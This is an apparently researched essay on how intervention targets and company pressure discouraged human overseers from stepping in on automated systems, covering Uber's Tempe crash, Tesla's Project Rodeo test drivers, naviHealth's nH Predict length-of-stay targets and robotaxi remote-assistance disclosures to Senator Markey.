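Accounts also differ on what Uber counted as an intervention. According to IBTimes UK, the figures left out accidental disengagements and those at the end of a journey, but Uber told Anand that its disengagements could include the car handing back control near the end of a trip. SiliconANGLE quotes a phrase from the documents that lists "early takeovers" with those two categories, but presents all three as things drivers were trying to prevent. The phrase more likely comes from the list of exclusions. If so, drivers could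 take over early without making the figure worse, and had less reason to hold back.

### The 13-mile target and the chief executive's ride

A year later, Uber was struggling to meet a target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona, according to company documents and two people familiar with the operation cited in *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayashi, 2018). The target was 16 times the fleet's figure for March 2017. Waymo had reported nearly 5,600 miles per intervention in California, but part of the gap came from differing definitions. Anand notes that Waymo's reports left out many thousands of routine disengagements a year.

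Uber's self-driving unit had a strong reason to look good, because Dara Khosrowshahi, who became chief executive in August 2017, had considered closing it. According to a passage of Wakabayashi's report quoted by Boing Boing (2018), the Arizona team wanted to take him on a ride without human interventions to show that the cars could handle unusual situations. Matousek, in *Uber employees were reportedly panicking to give their new CEO a glitch-free ride*, dates the plan to April 2018. Whoever supervised the car on that ride would have had a clear incentive not to intervene. But according to Morris (2018), in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*, Khosrowshahi cancelled the visit, and Uber said this had nothing to do with the crash.

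Meanwhile, Uber's total test miles rose from one million in September 2017 to more than three million by the time of the crash, Matousek reports. In September and October 2017, the company also went from two staff in each car to one. Until then, a colleague in the passenger seat had recorded unusual events on a laptop while the test driver watched the road. Uber said that a new tablet had made recording simple enough for the driver to do alone, and that the change allowed it to run more cars, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) crash report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

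Some employees warned managers that a driver working alone might lose concentration. A software engineer quoted in Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* compared the extra work to "watching their cellphone 10 to 15% of the time". Days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager, emailed the unit's leaders about test drivers' poor behaviour and asked for the second person back, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018).

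Uber said that the second person had only taken notes and was never responsible for safety. But Ryan Kelley, a former test driver in Pittsburgh, told CityLab that the second person also watched the sidewalks for people about to step into traffic. The NTSB concluded that removing the second person gave the driver more to do and took away a safeguard.

### Software that held back from braking

Uber's software defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or increasing the braking force very abruptly. When it detected an emergency, it did not brake for one second, a design the NTSB calls "action suppression". The software used this time to check whether the hazard was real and to look for another path. The driver could also take over, but got no alert. If braking within the software's limits could still prevent a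 collision after the pause, the car braked. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and began to slow gradually, rather than braking as hard as it could to soften the impact.

Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the pause because of false alarms, and the cars did brake for imaginary hazards. In Business Insider's *Uber employees describe a stressful and 'ridiculous' culture*, Kelley says that one day in December 2017 his car braked hard for anyone walking on a sidewalk. After three hours his head was pounding and his vision was blurred. The manager responsible for safety tried the car himself and suspended the route until engineers had fixed the fault. Sudden braking can also endanger the car behind. Other vehicles rear-ended Uber's test cars in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents recorded in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, though the NTSB does not say how many followed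 a false alarm.

Insiders gave Business Insider another reason, which Brad Templeton discusses in 4brad's *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*. They said engineers were told before Khosrowshahi's ride to make the cars smoother and to allow no more than one obvious mistake per demonstration, such as braking for something that wasn't there. Slashdot's *At an All-Hands Meeting, Uber CEO Said The Company Deserves Some Fault* summarises Business Insider's investigation but refers to a year-end demonstration, so it is unclear which event the engineers were preparing for. Khosrowshahi told staff that the investigation did not truly reflect the unit, but also that "we have screwed up", according to the transcript in Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*.

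The two reasons are compatible, because a false alarm can cause a rear-end collision and also spoil a demonstration. Uber's bad-experience measure added to the pressure for smoothness because it counted harsh braking, apparently even when the braking was necessary. Engineers can improve such a figure by raising the software's threshold for braking, much as a supervisor can reduce an intervention count by raising their own threshold for intervening. The pause is well documented, but the evidence connecting it to the demonstration comes from the insiders' accounts.

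Templeton argues that a less responsive car would have been acceptable with good test drivers, who notice a pedestrian early and brake before an emergency develops. Uber's design relied on drivers to do this, but the company had removed the driver's colleague from the car and rarely checked whether drivers were paying attention.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber car in autonomous mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and ignored her previous positions each time the classification changed, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. The one-second pause used up most of the remaining time, and the car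 hit her at 39 mph.

The pause probably mattered less than the late recognition. The NTSB's figures imply that the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the emergency began. The software could only increase its braking gradually, by 5 metres per second squared each second. Even if it had started braking at once, the car would have been travelling at about 35 mph when it reached Herzberg. Volvo, which built the car, had fitted its own automatic braking, but Uber's system switched this off in autonomous mode because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement.

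The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put it, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her last glance down began about six seconds before the impact and ended one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

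The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risks inadequately, overseeing its drivers ineffectively and lacking measures against automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less carefully when it seldom fails. Other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona's oversight of testing was weak.

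Pressure to keep interventions low cannot easily explain this crash, because the driver was not looking at the road. Pressure to drive more miles may have contributed indirectly, since it was one reason to put drivers in cars alone.

### What Uber's drivers stood to lose

Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that Uber paid or disciplined drivers according to their number of takeovers. The Tempe driver had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017, which Uber said was based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. Uber disciplined drivers for other reasons, such as breaking its phone rule. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 drivers who had done so, retrained nine and dismissed nine.

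Uber also dismissed Kelley, saying that he had let the car roll through a stop sign and failed to report it. Kelley denied this to Business Insider and believed that he had lost his job for raising safety concerns. A driver who accepted Uber's version would have learned that it was risky to let the car make a mistake.

Drivers did feel pressure to cover distance. Kelley told CityLab that they never had mileage goals, but that some managers pressed him to drive further and skip breaks. According to Business Insider, he said the team was under such pressure in December 2017 that drivers avoided bathroom stops. Uber replied that drivers could rest as needed without consequences. This pressure gave drivers little reason to avoid takeovers, because taking over barely reduced the distance they covered. When the Tempe driver had to take control earlier in her last trip, she put the car back in autonomous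 mode ten seconds later.

Having to report takeovers may have slightly deterred drivers from taking over. After a takeover, the tablet showed two icons for ten seconds, "Critical" for a potentially hazardous situation and "Autonomy" for a harmless one, which usually involved odd behaviour by the car. Drivers had to press one if they could and report the event to a supervisor later. JR West's train drivers similarly had to report emergency braking, but they also risked retraining.

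A footnote to the NTSB's description of how the software responded to emergencies is more worrying. The NTSB writes there that Uber expected the driver to intervene "only if circumstances were truly collision-imminent", and not because the system had made an error or misclassified an object. If drivers had applied this literally, they would have waited to be sure that a collision was coming while the software paused to let them act. But the "Autonomy" icon shows that Uber also anticipated takeovers in harmless situations, and it trained drivers to look out for hazards such as jaywalkers. The footnote does not show how drivers interpreted the rule or whether managers enforced it.

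Uber's self-driving unit had a target for miles per intervention, insiders describe pressure for smooth rides, and the software limited hard braking. It is unknown whether drivers also held back from intervening, and the fall in interventions per mile between 2017 and 2018 cannot settle the question. Uber's logs and in-car cameras could have helped answer it by showing how quickly drivers who were watching the road responded to similar hazards before and after the company set the target.

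### Project Rodeo

In October 2024 Business Insider reported on Project Rodeo, a Tesla programme for testing the company's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, on public roads. Its reporters interviewed nine current and former test drivers and three engineers, most of whom asked to remain anonymous. *Being a Tesla Self-Driving Tester Sounds Like the Most Stressful Job Ever* (Braga, 2024) describes several teams within the project. The "golden manual" team drove by the rules without driver assistance. The "critical intervention" team let the software handle the whole drive and took over only to prevent a collision.

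Three drivers from the critical intervention team and five others who knew its work confirmed that it trained people this way, according to passages quoted in Electrek's *Tesla self-driving test driver*. With the software in control, cars ran red lights, swerved into other lanes and broke speed limits. Internal documents also described such incidents. The drivers said they didn't take over because their supervisors encouraged them to try to avoid intervening.

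Braga reports that drivers outside the critical intervention team also felt this pressure. When drivers intervened because they were uncomfortable, supervisors told them they had taken over too soon, and drivers believed their jobs depended on letting risky situations continue. John Bernal, a former test driver and data analyst, said that Tesla never told him to break the law on purpose but strongly implied that he should. He said he was trained to wait until the wheels touched the white line before braking hard.

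Another former driver recalled a training drive on which the car lunged at a cyclist, who jumped off his bike in terror. The driver braked when the car was about three feet away. His trainer called this "perfect" and said it was exactly what Tesla wanted.

The Tesla drivers' accounts are much more direct evidence of delayed intervention than anything from Uber. Several drivers described the same practice, and some said they waited because of what supervisors told them. But the accounts come from only nine people, most of them unnamed, and former employees may have grievances. They also don't show how often supervisors criticised early takeovers across the company. Neither Braga nor Electrek reports a response from Tesla to the allegations, although Electrek notes that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, says the company puts safety first.

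### Why engineers want late takeovers

When a driver takes over early, engineers can't see what the car would have done next. A former engineer on Tesla's Autopilot, an earlier driver-assistance system, said that if drivers keep stepping in too early, engineers never reach the exact moment that explains the car's decision. Another former engineer compared the software to a child who can't learn to ride a bike because a parent never lets go.

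This loss is real, and the threshold formula can include it. Let *i* be the value to the company of seeing what the car does next. The company loses that information whenever the driver takes over, whether or not harm was coming, so *i* has the same effect as a penalty on every intervention, and the threshold becomes (*c* + *i*) / (*h* + *c*). But the company gains the information while a cyclist or another driver may suffer the harm, so a threshold that suits the company can be too high for everyone else on the road.

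Engineers can get some of the same information more safely. A counterfactual replay simulates what would have happened without the takeover, though it relies on assumptions about how other people would have reacted. On a closed track, engineers can let the car make its mistake without endangering the public. According to Electrek, Waymo reportedly has a team that does similar work to the critical intervention team's in closed environments with dummies. Uber also used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its drivers. A track offers a narrower range of situations than public roads, which is presumably why Tesla's engineers wanted the road data, but it is suitable for studying a known fault such as running red lights.

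According to Templeton, test drivers are usually told to intervene at any sign of risk. Tesla gave its critical intervention team nearly the opposite instruction. As stated, Tesla's instruction resembles the expectation in the NTSB's footnote about Uber, but the Tesla drivers also describe trainers and supervisors who put it into practice.

### The cost of a one-second delay

Figures from the Tempe crash show the danger of waiting to brake. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (19.7 metres per second), and police calculated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. At that rate, it would need about 21 metres to stop. A one-second delay before braking would add nearly 20 metres, almost doubling the distance.

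Suppose that a driver waits until the last moment at which full braking would stop the car just short of a stationary obstacle, and then waits *t* seconds longer. If *v* is the car's speed and *a* its deceleration, the braking distance is *v*²/2*a*, and the delay uses up *vt* of it. The car then hits the obstacle at a speed of

√(2*avt*),

as long as the delay is short enough for the driver to brake at all before the impact.

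| Extra delay | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 13 mph |
| 0.25 seconds | 21 mph |
| 0.5 seconds | 30 mph |
| 1 second | 42 mph |

Because of the square root, impact speed rises fastest in the first fraction of a second of delay. A delay of a tenth of a second turns a near miss into a collision at 13 mph, and after a full second, braking makes almost no difference. The delay includes the driver's reaction time, so a driver who decides to brake only at the last moment will brake too late to avoid a collision.

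A driver with two seconds to spare can wait one second and still stop safely, so most late takeovers end without harm. None of the nine drivers in Business Insider's account had been in a crash involving the software, but nine people is a small sample for judging the risk of a rare event.

The same braking rate gives an idea of the margins the Tesla drivers described. If Bernal meant the line where cars must stop at a junction, a car travelling at 25 mph would stop about seven metres past it, even if he braked the instant the wheels touched the line. A car three feet from a cyclist directly in its path can stop in time only if it is going slower than about 9 mph. In that incident, the car must have been moving slowly or not heading straight for the cyclist, or the cyclist must have got out of the way.

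### Targets and instructions

A driver who is given a target has to work out what the company wants. Uber's managers could ask for more miles per intervention and sincerely expect the improvement to come from the software, while a driver might take the target as a reason to wait longer before intervening. It would be hard to prove afterwards that the target had caused the delay. If the employer instead tells drivers explicitly when to intervene, it chooses the threshold itself, and training materials and witnesses can show what the threshold was.

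The remedies differ too. Uber could have reduced any pressure on its drivers by dropping the 13-mile target or by telling them that precautionary takeovers would never count against the team. Ending the count of takeovers would not help a Tesla driver whose supervisor objects to the timing of each one. That driver needs a different instruction and protection from being fired for taking over early.

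In both arrangements, the person at the wheel can be blamed for a crash. Prosecutors charged the Tempe driver with negligent homicide. A Tesla test driver who waited to intervene, as instructed, and hit someone might face a similar charge, and would probably need training records or a colleague's testimony to prove that the delay was company practice.

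## Case managers held to an algorithm's forecast at naviHealth

At naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth Group, case managers could ask for a patient to stay in a nursing home longer than an algorithm had forecast. The company's written goal in 2023 was for case managers to keep their patients' combined stays less than 1% above the forecasts. Former employees have said that missing the goal put their jobs at risk. UnitedHealth disputes their account of how it used the forecast and the goal.

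### The forecast and the people who could overrule it

naviHealth manages care after a hospital stay for Medicare Advantage plans. These are the privately run alternative to Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans and some people with disabilities. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days in a nursing home after three days in hospital. Nursing homes had long profited from keeping patients longer than necessary, so insurers had a legitimate reason to question long stays.

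Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, describe how the algorithm, nH Predict, works. A case manager enters the patient's diagnoses and answers questions such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon. The software finds similar people in a database of 6 million past patients and estimates the length of stay. For a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure and kidney disease, it forecast a stay of 17 days.

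Case managers are licensed nurses and therapists who can learn things the forecast leaves out, such as an infection caught since admission or a family unable to give intravenous drugs at home. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), they can approve more days but cannot refuse them. They refer doubtful cases to a physician, who compares the patient's records with Medicare's criteria and makes any denial. The forecast helps case managers choose when to review a patient, but they make the final choice of date. A case manager who approves or requests days beyond the forecast is therefore intervening.

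The physicians were supposed to provide a second human check. In 2021, case managers complained that physicians were cutting off coverage for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor told the case managers that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing", Ross and Herman report. naviHealth told Ross and Herman that it was unaware of the complaints and that it trained its physicians to read every document in a case.

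### From 3% to 1%

The internal documents that STAT obtained set a target of less than 3% above the forecast for 2022 and less than 1% for 2023. A 2023 staff presentation compared case managers' monthly results with the target. They met it early in the year but went over it in the summer, so the target had not stopped all extensions.

Three former case managers said that their supervisors focused on this figure and that they could be disciplined or fired for missing it. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist and the only one Ross and Herman name in that article, lost her job in spring 2023. She said this was for missing performance goals, including the one for length of stay, and for late paperwork, so the length-of-stay target may not have been decisive.

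It is harder to establish that case managers asked for fewer extensions because of the target. Those interviewed said physicians refused most of their requests, which would discourage asking even without a target. Lynch said meeting the numbers meant disregarding patients' needs. She described a 78-year-old man recovering from knee surgery who could not climb the stairs at home. Her manager had her ask whether the nursing home had taught him to go up and down on his bottom. But Lynch also thought Medicare's rules did not seem to support a longer stay for him.

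Training materials encouraged case managers to defend the forecast. If a nurse argued that a patient was not safe to leave, the case manager was to reply that the forecast was based on comparable patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" naviHealth said the materials were meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay.

The gap between patients' actual stays and the forecasts can shrink because the forecasts have improved or because staff hold patients to them. If naviHealth adds the shortened stays to its database, those stays will make later forecasts look more accurate.

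### Ten patients and 101 days

The target applied to an average across patients. In STAT's example, if the algorithm allots ten patients 100 days in total, they can stay no more than 101 days between them. One patient can therefore stay much longer than forecast if others leave early.

Suppose the algorithm forecasts ten days for each of ten patients, who need 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 days. Their needs total 100 days, so the forecast is right on average, but four patients need extensions, which total ten days.

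If the four patients who recover early go home early, they free ten days, and the target allows every justified extension. If they stay until the forecast date, only one spare day remains, enough for the patient who needs 11 days. The second situation is plausible because, according to Ross and Herman, naviHealth told staff to time their reviews so that patients could leave exactly on the forecast date.

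The forecast may also be too low for a particular group. If each of the ten patients needs one day more than before, six of them need extensions, totalling 16 days. Early departures free only six days, so the 1% target allows only seven days of extensions.

| Situation | Extra days needed | Justified extensions that fit in full, 3% target | Justified extensions that fit in full, 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
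| Early recoverers leave early | 10 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Nobody leaves before the forecast date | 10 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Everyone needs a day more, and early recoverers leave early | 16 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| The target applies to each patient separately | 10 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

In the third situation, a case manager can fit in the most extensions by granting the short ones and refusing the two patients, probably the sickest, who need four or five more days.

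If patients' needs varied as widely as in the first situation, a case manager with ten patients would exceed the 1% limit by chance about 45% of the time, even if the forecasts were right on average and every patient stayed exactly as long as necessary. With 300 patients, the chance would still be about 24%, and across many thousands it would be close to zero. A 1% limit could therefore be a reasonable check on a company's forecasts but a poor way to judge one employee.

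naviHealth told STAT that the target was based on company-wide data, but the 2023 document listed it among a case manager's own performance goals. That document also included "short stays", where a patient soon returns to hospital or chooses to recover at home. The 2022 document did not mention them. If naviHealth had previously left them out, the change made the new target easier to meet than the fall from 3% to 1% suggests. It would also mean that a patient who deteriorated and went back to hospital after two days left room for someone else's extension.

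### UnitedHealth's reply

UnitedHealth told STAT that nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need and that physicians base denials on Medicare's coverage criteria. It said it was false that naviHealth gives employees incentives to use a tool to deny care. naviHealth added that the target was one of several performance measures. It said supervisors would look into the reasons if a case manager missed the target, but would not apply it to an individual patient's care or judge an employee on it alone.

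UnitedHealth Group has argued in court that case managers' performance measures are irrelevant because only physicians can deny coverage. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the algorithm itself denies care, but case managers decide which cases reach a physician. If they can approve extra days on their own, a performance target gives them a reason to refer doubtful cases to a physician, who may deny coverage.

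A physician's review may not be independent of the forecast either. In 2019 a naviHealth physician cited a forecast of 16.6 days when he or she said that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, no longer met Medicare's criteria. That was before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020, and Walter had a different insurer, so the case does not show how physicians work now.

Another part of naviHealth may have begun to count approvals directly. Until November 2023, rules prevented its front-line reviewers from approving rehabilitation for most people who already lived in nursing homes. One employee told Ross and Herman that after naviHealth lifted the rules, managers asked reviewers to log each such approval in a spreadsheet. The employee refused, objecting that managers could not give reviewers more freedom and then monitor how they used it. A spokesperson said she was unaware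 of the instruction.

### What appeals can prove

In the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), patients and their families allege that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal, a figure widely repeated as nH Predict's error rate. They make the allegation "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but has not established. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the allegation and suggests that the figure describes the whole market. The plaintiffs' other well-known figure, that only 0.2% of policyholders appeal, comes from a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which are a different kind of insurance.

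Better figures exist for Medicare Advantage as a whole, though they cover requests for advance approval rather than decisions to end a nursing home stay. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that insurers denied 3.2 million such requests in 2023. About 12% of the denials led to an appeal, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded.

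Patients appealed about 12% of denials and won 80% of those appeals, so about 10% of all denials were overturned. Because the other 88% were never reviewed on appeal, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere between about 10% and 98%, even if every appeal reached the right result. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 80% too high an estimate for denials in general, but some of the sickest patients may be unable to appeal.

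A high success rate on appeal is still a good reason to examine an insurer's decisions, but it doesn't measure the forecast's error rate. To measure that, researchers would have to compare the forecast stays with the days patients needed. naviHealth could not point STAT to any peer-reviewed study of this kind. Appeals also don't show whether the target influenced case managers. A useful test would compare how often case managers requested extensions for similar patients before and after the target became stricter.

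The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) cites a Senate report's finding that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase cannot be attributed to the documented targets, because they date from 2022 and 2023 and because naviHealth's arrival changed more than the algorithm.

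Appeals also gave naviHealth a rough measure of missed interventions, because a successful appeal suggests that someone should have extended the stay. Lynch said her supervisor told her that her patients appealed too often. In principle, such a measure could balance the target by giving case managers a reason to request more extensions. But naviHealth had case managers ask patients why they had appealed, which one former case manager called "almost like a threat". The company said it wanted to understand unresolved problems, not to intimidate anyone.

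### Slower harm than on the road

naviHealth's case managers risked no injury and did not always find out what happened to patients after discharge, whereas a test driver who waits too long may be hurt in the crash and learns of the mistake within seconds. The case managers' own share of the harm in the threshold formula was mainly distress, so a modest penalty could have outweighed it. The distress was considerable for some of them. Lynch found it hard to look patients in the eye when they knew that her visit meant a denial was coming.

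Patients can also appeal, whereas nobody can reverse a collision. Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, and her doctor ordered her to keep weight off it for at least six weeks. The algorithm forecast a stay of 15 days, and UnitedHealthcare stopped paying soon afterwards. She lost two appeals, and the bill had reached almost $40,000 by the time a judge ruled that the insurer should pay for her whole stay of nearly three months. Winning an appeal does not make up for the therapy a patient missed by going home because the family could not pay.

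Patients who win an appeal may soon face another denial. One former case manager said a supervisor told her to request new medical records immediately after a successful appeal so that the review could start again. naviHealth said that repeated denials happen for several reasons, including that something keeping the patient from going home, such as the lack of a ramp, has been fixed.

Harm that develops slowly is harder to trace to a decision. Gary Bent, who was recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals and lost a third. The day after he came home, he went to hospital, where he spent three weeks recovering from bacterial meningitis. Ross and Herman's account does not establish whether a longer stay would have prevented the illness or led to an earlier diagnosis.

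The target was written down, so it is easier to establish what naviHealth wanted from its staff than what Tesla's supervisors wanted from test drivers. Public evidence of how the target affected the staff's decisions again comes mainly from former employees.

### Medicare's rules and the lawsuit

Since 1 January 2024, a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage insurers to judge medical necessity "based on the circumstances of the specific individual". Steinbrook (2024), in *Outrage of the Month*, explains that insurers may still use algorithms, but not ones that ignore those circumstances. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, told STAT that software may help predict how long a patient will stay. The prediction alone cannot justify ending care, and a clinician must first reassess the patient.

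These requirements concern how an insurer reaches each decision, so an insurer could have a physician assess every patient individually and still judge case managers by their patients' average length of stay. Toby Edelman, a lawyer at the Center for Medicare Advocacy, told STAT that putting the algorithm into performance goals conflicts with *Fox v. Bowen*, a 1987 ruling that barred denials based on unauthorised blanket rules. naviHealth says that its physicians provide the individual assessment the ruling requires.

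In November 2023, 32 House Democrats suggested that CMS compare algorithms' guidance with insurers' actual decisions. Steinbrook supports the idea. Close agreement would show CMS where to investigate, but it would not prove that staff were afraid to depart from the forecast, because the forecast might be accurate.

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in the same month. They cite STAT's reporting for their allegations about the 1% target and discipline, so those allegations are not independent evidence. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims remain, and they depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

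In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota rejected UnitedHealth's argument that case managers' performance measures are irrelevant. The court ordered the company to produce documents going back to November 2017 on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined case managers and physicians. The documents could show whether naviHealth punished people for missing the target, and whether discipline increased when the target became stricter.

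In September 2026 UnitedHealth Group denied the plaintiffs' whole paragraph about the 1% target, including the allegation that it limited employees' discretion. The denial doesn't necessarily mean there was no target, since naviHealth's spokesperson had discussed it with STAT in 2023. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent other patients. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

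## Remote assistants and robots that learn from corrections

naviHealth's case managers could question a forecast whenever they saw a reason to. A remote assistant, who helps a driverless car from a distance, usually waits for the car to request help, so the number of interventions depends first on how the car's software is set. In early 2026 seven American companies declined to tell a senator how often their staff help. Robot developers also use human corrections as training data, and a supervisor who holds back may then change how the robot behaves.

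### How an assistant answers a request

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent the seven companies 14 questions about their remote staff. In its reply, Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, compares its assistants to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. The assistants give information to the truck, and its software acts on a suggestion only if it can do so safely.

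Waymo's reply gives more detail. The car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could confidently continue alone. Software passes the request to an available assistant with the right certification. The assistant sees camera feeds and a 3D model of the car's surroundings, according to Gizmodo's *Tesla Goes Ahead and Admits Its Robotaxis Are Sometimes Fully Human-Controlled*. The assistant may only have to click an answer to a question, such as whether a street is closed. For a harder problem, the assistant suggests a path, which the car can reject. The assistant then returns to a pool to take the next request from any car.

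A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. Connection delays are therefore more dangerous, because the car has moved by the time the driver sees the picture. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. At 30 mph, a car travels more than three metres in 250 milliseconds. Waymo does not use remote driving. Its specially trained staff can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, but they have done so only in training. Tesla's staff can take direct control as a last resort when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph.

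An assistant who confirms the car's plan has not intervened. A missed intervention can happen because the car never sent a request or because the assistant gave a wrong answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from an assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. All seven companies had assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

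### What the companies told Markey

Markey asked how often assistance sessions took place, per mile or per trip, and what proportion led to human input that changed the car's plan. The second figure would have been close to a true intervention count. None of the companies gave either figure. Markey also asked how they measured their assistants' performance, and the table summarises both sets of answers in the seven letters.

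| Company | On how often staff help | On how it assesses them |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | The frequency "varies" | Unspecified measures of efficiency and performance |
| May Mobility | Confidential, always changing and not comparable between companies | Data on each assistant, and observation by managers |
| Motional | No rate, only a change in the mix of requests | Requests completed, and time taken to connect and resolve them |
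| Nuro | Details could harm security or privacy, or reveal proprietary information | Continuing monitoring, without details |
| Tesla | No answer, citing trade secrets for what it left out | Random audits of whether staff took the correct action |
| Waymo | A trade secret, and "not material" to understanding the system's performance | Correctness and handling time |
| Zoox | No answer | Regular tests and audits, and live supervision |

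Motional came closest to giving a useful figure. In 2022 about 90% of its remote interactions helped cars around unusual stationary obstacles, and that share is now about 6%. The change in share does not establish how much the total fell, because other kinds of requests may have become more common. If they had stayed at the same level, the total would have fallen by almost 90%. Waymo wrote that its requests per mile had fallen materially, but it also gave no number.

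Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, thinks companies have a reason to keep quiet. She told Wired that disclosure "would make it clear how not-capable these systems really are" (quoted in Tangermann, *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*). Separately, the letters to Markey offer other explanations. Waymo wrote that the figures would give competitors insight into its engineering progress and plans for growth. It also argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure, since the car resolves the vast majority before an assistant answers.

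Waymo's second argument is a good reason not to publish the raw number alone. It does not justify withholding the proportion of sessions that changed the car's plan, since that figure excludes requests the car resolved by itself. Withholding the proportion leaves the public unable to check Cummings's claim, but it does not prove her right, because competitors could learn something from that figure too.

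### What Cruise disclosed in 2023

Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, gave figures in November 2023 after a New York Times report about its staff. According to the passage quoted on the Italian mailing list Nexa (2023), workers intervened every 2.5 to five miles, and the company had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle.

Gizmodo reported that Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, responded in an online forum that cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time on average in complex urban areas. A spokesperson said this amounted to one session every four to five miles. In a passage reproduced in Newsio's *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023), Vogt added that the car often opened a session before it was clear that it would need help, that it resolved many of these sessions before a human looked, and that many others were confirmations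 that took seconds.

There must therefore have been fewer interventions than sessions, but Cruise did not say how many fewer. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in 2024, and the figures describe one company's technology from three years ago, so they are a poor guide to how often today's cars need help.

### Fewer requests, more cars per assistant

How often cars request help affects the cost of running a fleet. If each car needs an assistant's attention 4% of the time, one assistant could in theory look after 25 cars, or 50 if the figure is 2%. Cruise employed one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*. If its cars needed attention 2% to 4% of the time, its assistants would have been busy 30% to 80% of the time.

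Companies need some of that slack because requests can arrive at the same time. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars sent more requests for confirmation than its staff could handle.

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty for some 3,000 robotaxis. That is one for every 43 cars, though not every car is on the road at once. At one assistant per 20 cars, the same fleet would need 150. Halving requests again might save another 35 posts, a small saving for a fleet of this size. Vogt similarly said that requests at Cruise were already rare enough that reducing them further would bring no huge cost benefit. For a company with few requests left to eliminate, the number of requests may matter more for its reputation than for its wage bill.

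Staff size is not enough to work out how often cars request help. Waymo's fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week. If its cars opened sessions as often as Cruise's did, they would open 800,000 to 1 million a week, and 70 assistants on duty at all times would have 42 to 53 seconds for each. Sessions last only seconds and many need no answer, so Waymo's staff could handle a rate as high as Cruise's, but the actual rate could also be far lower.

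A company can reduce its cars' requests for help by improving the cars or by programming them to wait until they are more certain they need it. The precautionary requests that both Vogt and Waymo describe would be the easiest to remove this way. There appears to be no published evidence that a company has done this to improve its figures. But companies would be more tempted to do it if Markey won disclosure of a single rate and journalists ranked them by it, as they did with disengagements in California.

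### Targets for individual operators

There appears to be no public evidence of a target that limits how often an individual robotaxi assistant, or a supervisor of delivery or warehouse robots, may intervene. No such target appears in the letters to Markey, but a company would be unlikely to disclose one to a senator who was investigating it.

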